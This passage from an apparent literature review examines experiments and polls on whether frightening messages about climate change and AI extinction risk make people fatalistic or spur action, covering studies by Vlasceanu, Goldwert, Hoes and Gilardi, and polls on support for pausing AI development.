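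When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each intervention, five interventions, including the consensus message, increased tree planting, although some of the negative effects remained. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the message, because people who read slowly and carefully may also be the kind who complete more pages.

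The task was also better at detecting discouragement than encouragement, because 53.1% of people in the control group completed all eight pages and no message could have raised their score. The researchers had excluded more than 24,000 people who failed an attention check or the practice page, which probably left an unusually diligent sample.

Previous research supports the task as a measure of willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. People who complete more pages also tend to report more environmentally friendly behaviour and donate more of their study payment to environmental groups. But the task involves a few minutes of dull work done alone, and someone who gives up on it might still vote for a carbon tax or join a protest. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier large experiments for focusing on individual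 behaviour such as tree planting when climate change requires collective solutions.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped because they thought the trees would achieve little. The researchers assumed that a fully grown tree absorbs 10 to 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, so even the maximum of eight trees would absorb at most 320 kilograms a year. Participants read that planting trees was one of the best ways to combat climate change, but someone who had just read about drowning cities could reasonably doubt it. If so, the gloomy text lowered response efficacy for one small action, which is a much smaller effect than convincing people that nothing can be done about the climate.

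Sharing took almost no effort. People only had to say whether they were willing to post a tip that cutting out meat and dairy for two of three daily meals could reduce food-related emissions by 60%, which the tip called "an easy way to fight #ClimateChange". The gloomy text had frightened them, but the message they were asked to share offered a simple remedy, so the result doesn't show that frightened people prefer to spread alarm. In Witte's extended parallel process model, sharing the tip would count as danger control if people thought it would help.

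Isabel Richter, another of the researchers, thinks that sharing can feel like taking action, so people consider their duty done. If so, agreeing to share might have directly reduced tree planting. But in all twelve groups, people who were willing to share planted more trees than people who were not. Richter could still be right, because people who care about the climate may be more likely to do both, yet plant slightly fewer trees than they would have if they hadn't first agreed to share. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether the sharing question comes before or after the tree task.

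Spampatti and Doell (2025), in *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, looked more closely at 5,167 people who had read the gloomy text. After reading, hope and indifference fell, while anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose. A combined score for these five rising emotions predicted stronger belief, more policy support, more willingness to share and more climate-friendly behaviour. Indifference predicted weak belief and inaction better than helplessness did.

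These findings come from a different kind of comparison than the drop in tree planting, so the two results may not conflict. The original experiment compared randomly assigned groups, so it can show that reading the gloomy text reduced the number of trees. Spampatti and Doell compared readers of the same text with one another, and those who became most upset may have cared most about the climate beforehand. Their correlation therefore cannot show that distress made anyone act. It is still some evidence against the demoralisation account, which predicts that the most distressed readers would act least.

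### How many people think it is too late?

Surveys that seem to measure climate fatalism often measure something else. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Finland and the United States. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56% believed that "humanity is doomed" and about 60% were very or extremely worried. According to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

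People who agree that humanity is doomed may think that nothing could save it, or they may expect governments not to do what would. Some of the other answers point to the second view. Distress was greater among those who thought their government's response was inadequate and who felt betrayed by it, and it makes little sense to feel betrayed by a government that could not have done anything.

More recent data on emotions are also ambiguous. GlobeScan's *Activating Societal Shift* (2025), a survey of 31,960 people in July and August 2025, ranked emotional responses to environmental news by region. Hopelessness came third in Europe, fourth in North America and fifth in Latin America, and was not in the top five in Asia-Pacific or in Africa and the Middle East. Hope came first everywhere except Europe, where fear and anxiety did. The ranking does not show what share of people felt hopeless,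 and someone can feel hopeless after reading the news and still think a different policy would work.

So neither the 56% nor the ranking measures how many people think it is too late to act. That share may be much smaller. One of the four belief statements in the 63-country test was that action is "necessary to avoid a global catastrophe", and average agreement across the four was 85.7 out of 100. A fatalist could agree that action is necessary and still expect it to fail, but most people who agree probably think a catastrophe can still be avoided.

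Mayer and Smith, in *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), studied fatalism as the belief that climate change cannot be stopped. In survey data from several countries, people who held this belief tended to be less willing to change their behaviour or pay to reduce climate change.

Marlon and colleagues, in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), distinguished two kinds of doubt among Americans. Constructive doubt is the worry that people may not do enough, while fatalistic doubt is the belief that humans cannot solve the problem. They also distinguished constructive hope, which rests on human effort, from false hope that God or nature will take care of things. Constructive hope and constructive doubt were associated with more support for climate policy and more willingness to take political action, while false hope and fatalistic doubt were associated with less of both.

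Asking people only whether they feel hopeful would miss these differences. A campaigner who fears that governments will fail and a neighbour who thinks disaster is certain might both answer no, although only the neighbour is a fatalist. Someone who trusts nature to correct itself might answer yes and do nothing. However, both studies found only correlations, and people who are already inactive may adopt fatalism as an excuse.

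### Distress, anger and activism

People distressed about climate change often take action. *From individual resilience to collective response*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that anger about the environment predicts collective action better than anxiety or grief does. Anger usually has a target, such as a company or a minister, and angry people often think the target could behave differently. This may be why anger goes with activism, but the data would also fit activists becoming angry after years of being ignored.

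People can also feel distressed and determined at the same time. In *Hope and Fear* (2026), a survey of older adolescents in Northern California, 84% said climate change made them nervous and 82% said it frustrated them, while 71% felt determined and 70% felt motivated. Students' scores for negative and positive emotions were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.17).

By contrast, *Decoding the Public's Real-Time Emotional and Cognitive Responses to the Changing Climate* cites a study in which people with more climate anxiety did less for the environment, and links this to lower efficacy. Efficacy may help explain why the findings differ. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* reports that the link between climate worry and saving energy at home depends on whether people expect their efforts to work.

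But threat and efficacy are hard to separate in surveys. The 2024 review reports moderately large positive correlations between concern about climate change and the belief that one can help to tackle it. Its explanation is that people who feel threatened may convince themselves that the threat can be reduced, because this helps them cope. If so, a frightening message could sometimes raise efficacy without mentioning a remedy, which Witte's model does not predict. Activism could also raise both concern and efficacy, since people who join a campaign learn more about the danger and meet others trying to reduce it.

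### Messages about what people can do together

Experiments can test whether a stronger belief in collective action makes people act. Goldwert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to a control group or to one of 17 interventions. They measured three kinds of advocacy: public, such as sharing a video or committing to attend a march; political, such as signing a petition or writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered; and financial, which included real donations.

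In the most consistently effective intervention, people learned about successful climate campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in advancing climate policy through the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. They were also told that taking part could make them happier and connect them with others, and were asked to write about such experiences. The intervention raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.30) and political advocacy by 6 (*d* = 0.16) compared with the control group.

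This is experimental evidence that the message caused people to do more, and it fits the hypothesis that people act when they see an action that could work. But the intervention combined collective efficacy with a promise of personal happiness, so we can't tell from the overall result which part was responsible.

An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred worked about as well, and had the largest effect on financial advocacy, at 6 points. Its call to fight "before it is too late" presented the danger as urgent but implied that there was still time.

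Telling people how much they contribute to the problem seems less useful. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 comparison of many interventions, found that feedback on people's own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote such feedback. Goldwert and colleagues cite earlier findings that focusing on individual action can make people feel helpless and worry that others will not do their share.

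Good news can also reduce motivation. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016) reports experiments by Hornsey and Fielding in which encouraging news about progress in reducing carbon emissions made climate change seem less risky and less distressing, and made readers less motivated to help. This is compatible with Goldwert's results because the two messages encouraged different kinds of hope. People have less reason to act if they learn that emissions are already under control, but more reason to join a campaign if they learn that an earlier one changed the law.

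Advocacy is much easier in an online study than elsewhere. Even in Goldwert's control group, 41% of people wrote to their representative and 65% committed to attending a climate march. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots advocacy or activism. Goldwert's participants were already taking part in a study when they were given the chance to write a letter. A message that works in that setting may do much less for someone who has to find a campaign, give up an evening and return the following month.

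## Experiments with messages about AI extinction risk

Researchers began testing warnings about AI more recently than warnings about disease or climate change, and their experiments provide much better evidence on fear than on fatalism. Nearly all the researchers measured whether people became more concerned, and some also measured support for regulation or a pause in development. Few asked whether people thought such measures would work, and none reported whether anyone had concluded that nothing could be done.

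### Fearful, hopeful and mixed warnings

A master's student at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or if they escaped human control. The fearful article covered only these risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The mixed article comes closest to Witte's description of a fear appeal.

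| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | What predicted a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of an AI catastrophe | Fearful | Feeling afraid, finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Hopeful, but not significantly ahead of the other two | Feeling afraid, believing regulation works, finding the article credible |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fearful | Feeling afraid; feeling hopeful predicted a lower score |
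| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fearful and hopeful, both with small effects | Feeling either emotion strongly |

On a seven-point scale, 9% of people who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The fearful article would probably have raised perceived risk further if readers had not found it less credible than the other articles.

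All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Even a warning without a remedy moved people towards caution, as fear appeals without efficacy statements did on average in the health experiments. The hopeful article did slightly better, which the student attributed partly to its readers' stronger belief that regulation would work. Feelings of hope did not seem to explain the difference, and frightened readers were more supportive than calm ones. People were most likely to support a regulator if they were afraid and thought it would work, as Witte's model predicts.

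This evidence for efficacy is weaker than it looks. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.23 or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller one between the articles. The student randomised the articles, not participants' beliefs, so the link between believing that regulation can work and supporting it is only a correlation.

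Hope had a different effect on support for a pause. Readers who have learned that researchers are making progress on safety have less reason to think everyone must stop. Hornsey and Fielding's encouraging news about carbon emissions had a similar effect. The student also noted that Republicans already perceived more risk from AI than other Americans but were less supportive of regulating it. A more frightening message might do little to persuade them if their main doubt is about the regulator rather than the danger.

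The student wrote all the articles and used only one for each tone, so the results may depend on differences between the articles other than tone. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Participants answered immediately after reading, and the study measured their intentions, not their behavior.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm even if they make people cautious. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a *Scientific American* essay that year, Hanna and Bender argued for focusing on the real harm AI already causes. In its simplest form, this distraction objection holds that people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased algorithms, deepfakes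 or lost jobs. Critics add that this change of subject suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative future than the faults of their current products.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about worry in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one subject, either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

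The extinction headlines increased concern about extinction. Ratings of how capable AI is of causing existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But people in every group of the third experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The extinction headlines did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, they increased belief in AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the same experiment, ratings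 of how likely those harms were rose by 0.36 points, which was also not significant after the correction.

The third experiment found no drop in perceived impact. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, and the reported *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. Half the people in the second experiment were British, so a drop in Britain alone is still possible, but chance is a simpler explanation.

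The result is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people much less worried about present harms, at least in the short term. It doesn't settle whether extinction warnings take newspaper space, research money or parliamentary time away from those harms. A committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't use it for facial recognition, even if its members worry about both. Experiments on readers also can't establish whose interests the warnings serve. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, therefore went too far in concluding from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present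 problems.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Because their article focuses on how people rated the risks, it reports neither result and does not show whether the extinction headlines led anyone to act.

### Before and after a warning

Several studies had no control group and compared people's answers before and after a warning. Participants who answer the same question twice can often guess how the researchers hope their answers will change, so these studies probably exaggerate the warnings' effects.

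*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a survey of 500 American and Dutch adults by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. The organisation gave each of ten groups of 50 a news article or video about the dangers of AI. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

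In April 2023 the organisation tested more news items on 300 Americans. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that an item from the *Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the news items raised the share of people who thought laboratories should pause training more powerful models for at least six months from 24% to 39%. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not stop rose from 22% to 35%.

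These increases may owe more to the proposed remedy than to the danger. The groups with the highest support afterwards had watched CNN and CNBC items that explicitly argued for a pause. Another group read a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a headline that described shutting AI down as the only way to deal with the threat. Yudkowsky's warnings are among the bleakest in the field, but these readers' stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 1.5 points out of ten, which equalled the largest increase for any item. However, there were only about 50 of them, and the referendum was imaginary.

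For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of them. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because participants chose from broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

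Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The share of the whole audience who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%. People who attend an evening lecture on human extinction are not typical of the public, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

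An even shorter warning seems to affect what people report about themselves. In an outreach pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a message has changed them, and some may have said "more" to be polite.

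In another experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one of several short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics. Both kinds increased concern, but stories about individuals increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the comparison between them is sound, but there was no control group that read no story. None of the stories was about human extinction, which has had no victims to describe. The most compelling story was about a nerve agent designed by AI, a potentially catastrophic weapon, and it was the only one about an imagined future event.

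### When the audience can build AI

AI researchers, unlike the public, could respond to a warning by building AI themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Each read a randomly assigned text, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence. The warnings included a sober account by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

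Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews that a short text rarely changes. However, the survey could also have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Only about 10% of those he invited had responded. The experts were also divided before they read anything: 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated.

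Asked what was most problematic about the text, one participant complained that the United States was restricting AI development while enemy nations were overtaking it, a view consistent with racing. Field did not test whether any of the texts made that view more common. For the question of whether warnings lead developers to race, this gap matters more than the lack of a clear effect on concern.

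### Did the warnings make people feel powerless?

The closest thing to a measured fall in efficacy comes from an experiment on a different subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The 97 people in this "Doomsday" group came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and became less confident in safety testing.

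Hou and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of about 37 for the loss of confidence, meaning the data were 37 times more likely if confidence had changed than if it had not. But they asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so the later questions may have led to more pessimistic answers regardless of the reading. They could check this by comparing the Doomsday group with the other readers, who answered the same questions, but their reported analysis compares only that group's answers before and after the reading.

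Even if the fall was real, participants lost confidence in only one remedy, testing. Someone who stops believing that tests can make AI safe may want companies to stop building it, which is less fatalistic than doing nothing and hoping the tests work. The same group's answers about whether humans would lose control of AI were inconclusive.

The studies differ widely in what they can establish:

| Study | Comparison group without an extinction or catastrophe warning | Results on policy support | Results on whether a remedy would work |
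|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford dissertation | Yes | Regulation and a pause | Yes, for regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Measured, but not reported in the article | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | Regulation and a pause | No |
| Kestin and Soares | No | Only whether the risk should be a global priority | No |
| Stories about victims | No | No | No |
| Field | Yes | No | Only whether people could switch AI off |
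| Hou and colleagues | Not in the analysis of the warning | No | Yes, for safety testing |

Researchers could measure resignation by asking people for the chance of extinction both with and without government action, then counting those who see no difference. Kestin and Soares asked only for the chance without it, since they told participants to assume that AI development would continue "largely unimpeded". The rise in their audience's estimates could therefore reflect growing despair, a growing belief that governments must intervene, or both.

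Experiments that deal directly with collective efficacy are rarer still. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two in which people learned that scientists agreed about the value of AI research. This made them more supportive of the research and more willing to raise awareness of it, partly by giving them hope. Hope played a larger part when people thought scientists could work together effectively. But these messages were about AI's benefits, and hope may work differently when the message is that AI could kill everyone.

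### Warnings about an arms race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a survey experiment that tested whether warnings increase support for racing. All participants read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a security official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave a similar warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

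The article quoting Musk caused a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The other two articles had little effect, and none clearly changed support for cooperation with China. The nationalist article may have had little effect because even the control group had just read that China was investing billions. The difference between the effects of Musk's and Hawking's warnings is harder to explain, since both described a catastrophic war. With three articles and two policies to compare, a single clear result could also be partly luck.

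Still, a warning reduced support for racing in this experiment. That warning described the race itself as the danger, so investing more was an obviously poor remedy. People warned that superintelligence could kill everyone can more easily conclude that a responsible country should build it first. The Existential Risk Observatory tested warnings closer to this kind, and support for military involvement in AI development did not rise after people read or watched them, although without a control group this is weak evidence. The result is consistent with Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 poll in which most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

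Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants compete as developers in a game. In each round, players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk. This risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They concluded that unsafe choices arose from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not from appetite for risk alone. However, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. The game therefore left out a reason to hurry in a real race to superintelligence, where a rival's recklessness could kill even a cautious developer.

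### Catastrophic or concrete?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms people can picture in their own lives. They want the public to demand limits on AI and think extinction warnings have failed to produce this demand. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

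In October 2025, they tested their case by showing 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk ranked last overall and in the bottom two for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

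This method ranks messages well but cannot show that any of them would mobilise people. Every choice had to produce a winner and a loser, so existential risk could have come last even if all 18 messages made people eager to act, and jobs could have come first even if none of them did. The study had no control group, and participants only picked messages, without having to sign or send anything.

The other experiments contradict the stronger claim that people react badly to extinction warnings. In the Oxford study, a frightening article increased perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause, and willingness to discuss the subject. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also made people more concerned about extinction. If people defended themselves against such messages by dismissing them, concern should have fallen or stayed the same. Trippenbach and colleagues take the idea that people avoid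 reminders of death from terror management theory, but this basis is also weak, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the theory's predictions.

The weaker claim, that concrete harms persuade more people, has better evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and the stories about individual victims raised concern more than statistics did. But some harms are both concrete and catastrophic. The story about a nerve agent designed by AI was the most compelling of its set, and in Trippenbach and colleagues' own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health.

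They also cite low numbers of Google searches for "AI extinction" as evidence that the public has not engaged with the danger. Newer data make this less convincing. In 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory reported that about a third of Americans named AI as a possible cause of human extinction without prompting (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). It suggested that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems had contributed to this awareness, so extinction warnings may have contributed little.

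Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about everyday harms to lead eventually to laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. Nobody has tested this, and parents who campaign against harmful chatbots might be satisfied with age checks, which would do nothing to restrain superintelligence. Even job loss, their most successful theme, may not lead to political action. People in their focus groups cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

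## Many believe AI could destroy humanity, few act on it

In American polls, the share of people who think AI might end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest figure, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest. Quinnipiac released its poll after AI researchers and company heads had issued public warnings that September. Two YouGov surveys, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), fall in between, as does a poll for POLITICO described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

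| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
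| POLITICO | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Much of this range comes from wording. Quinnipiac asked people whether they were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire. The Argument's poll measured how many voters thought extinction was likely, and far fewer did.

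*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that reports the Yahoo/YouGov results, claims that belief in the danger rose "on cue" after the September warnings, but it compares polls that asked different questions. Quinnipiac University asked the same question about AI's effect on daily life in two polls, both called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm than good, and in September 53% did. The question wasn't about extinction, but the warnings don't seem to have changed people's general view of AI.

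Most Americans want restraint, although the share who would stop development depends on the options a poll offers. In the POLITICO poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people favour racing. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten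 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

About half of POLITICO's respondents thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned of human extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What "almost certain" measures

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the 17% who answered "almost certain" in the POLITICO poll "quite fatalistic about the tech". But their answer is a forecast that partly depends on what they expect governments and companies to do. Someone who thinks a treaty would prevent the catastrophe but expects no government to sign one could answer "almost certain" without being a fatalist.

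Views on policy also varied independently of certainty. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to answer "almost certain", yet 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. The share of the 17% who wanted a pause would be a better clue to fatalism, because a person who thought nothing could prevent extinction would have little reason to support one, except to gain time.

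### Expecting AI to be built anyway

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned a survey that asked more directly about perceived inevitability. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals and pursue complex goals on its own, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at almost every mental task.

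Three-quarters of respondents expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and only 15% thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. About half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards.

Most respondents still wanted AI to be regulated. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports from the same survey that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. Since 75% expected expert-level AI, at least 48% must have both expected it and supported heavy regulation.

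The pollsters also scored people on how well they knew what AI could already do. Those who scored highest were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and the most likely to oppose building it under current conditions, meaning they wanted developers to prove it safe first or never build it.

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expected superhuman AI | Opposed building it under current conditions |
|---|---|---|
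| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

By contrast, people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were less likely than average to expect superhuman AI (59%), and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. If believing that superhuman AI is inevitable made people welcome it, we would expect the opposite pattern. But most participants could not build AI, so the survey doesn't test whether this belief leads developers to race.

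Expecting AI is also different from thinking that nobody could stop it. Some participants may have thought that a ban would work but Congress would never pass one. Other polls on control are just as hard to interpret. Futurism reports that 67% of more than 4,400 adults in a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. Those respondents may have been thinking of machines that can't be switched off or of unforeseeable side effects.

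Spoken answers come closer to showing fatalism. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded their reactions to an executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Nearly half expressed fear or firm opposition. A smaller share seemed resigned and thought the process had gone too far to stop. Their resignation was about jobs, and people may feel differently about extinction.

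Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." He was describing his own lack of influence and did not say whether he thought a government could control it. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) interpreted a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 as showing fatalism, but the results it reported were about lost jobs and distrust of the political parties. Someone can distrust both parties and still think that a better one could regulate AI.

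### Marches, signatures and votes

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the two groups behind the march, called it the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety. SmarterArticles takes the small turnout as proof that fear of extinction doesn't lead people to act. But most people never march for the causes they support, and the polls it compares with the London march are of Americans.

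Few people have signed even a statement, which takes little effort. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 100,000 people worldwide signed. Even if they had all been American, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the country's adults, although 64% of American adults in the institute's own poll wanted a pause. Many of those who didn't sign had probably never heard of the statement, so not signing is weak evidence of whether they thought it would work.

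Even people who thought AI was likely to cause extinction rarely ranked it among their top election issues. Only 6% of all voters in The Argument's survey named it one of their two most important issues. The published figures imply that about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but the belief seems to have had little effect on whether people prioritized AI.

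SmarterArticles adds that AI did not appear among the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. But Gallup wrote the list, so respondents couldn't have chosen AI.

Voters who did care about AI often had no obvious candidate to support. In a March 2026 poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% thought both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. Among the eight policy areas compared in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), AI regulation had the largest share of people who thought Kamala Harris would have done about the same as Donald Trump, though that share was only 24%. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll that October found most voters dissatisfied with both the administration and Congress. These voters may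 believe that regulation would work but see no way to vote for it.

Voters had a more direct choice in local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that voters sided against the data centres in almost every case. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

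These results fit the hypothesis that people act when they see an action that could work. Residents could vote on a particular building in their own area, without first finding a campaign or persuading Congress. But the results support the hypothesis only if residents were responding to the danger of AI, and most of the evidence suggests they had other motives.

### Utility bills, distant dangers and shallow beliefs

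Opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Those were the only reasons the pollsters offered, so people who also feared AI itself could not say so.

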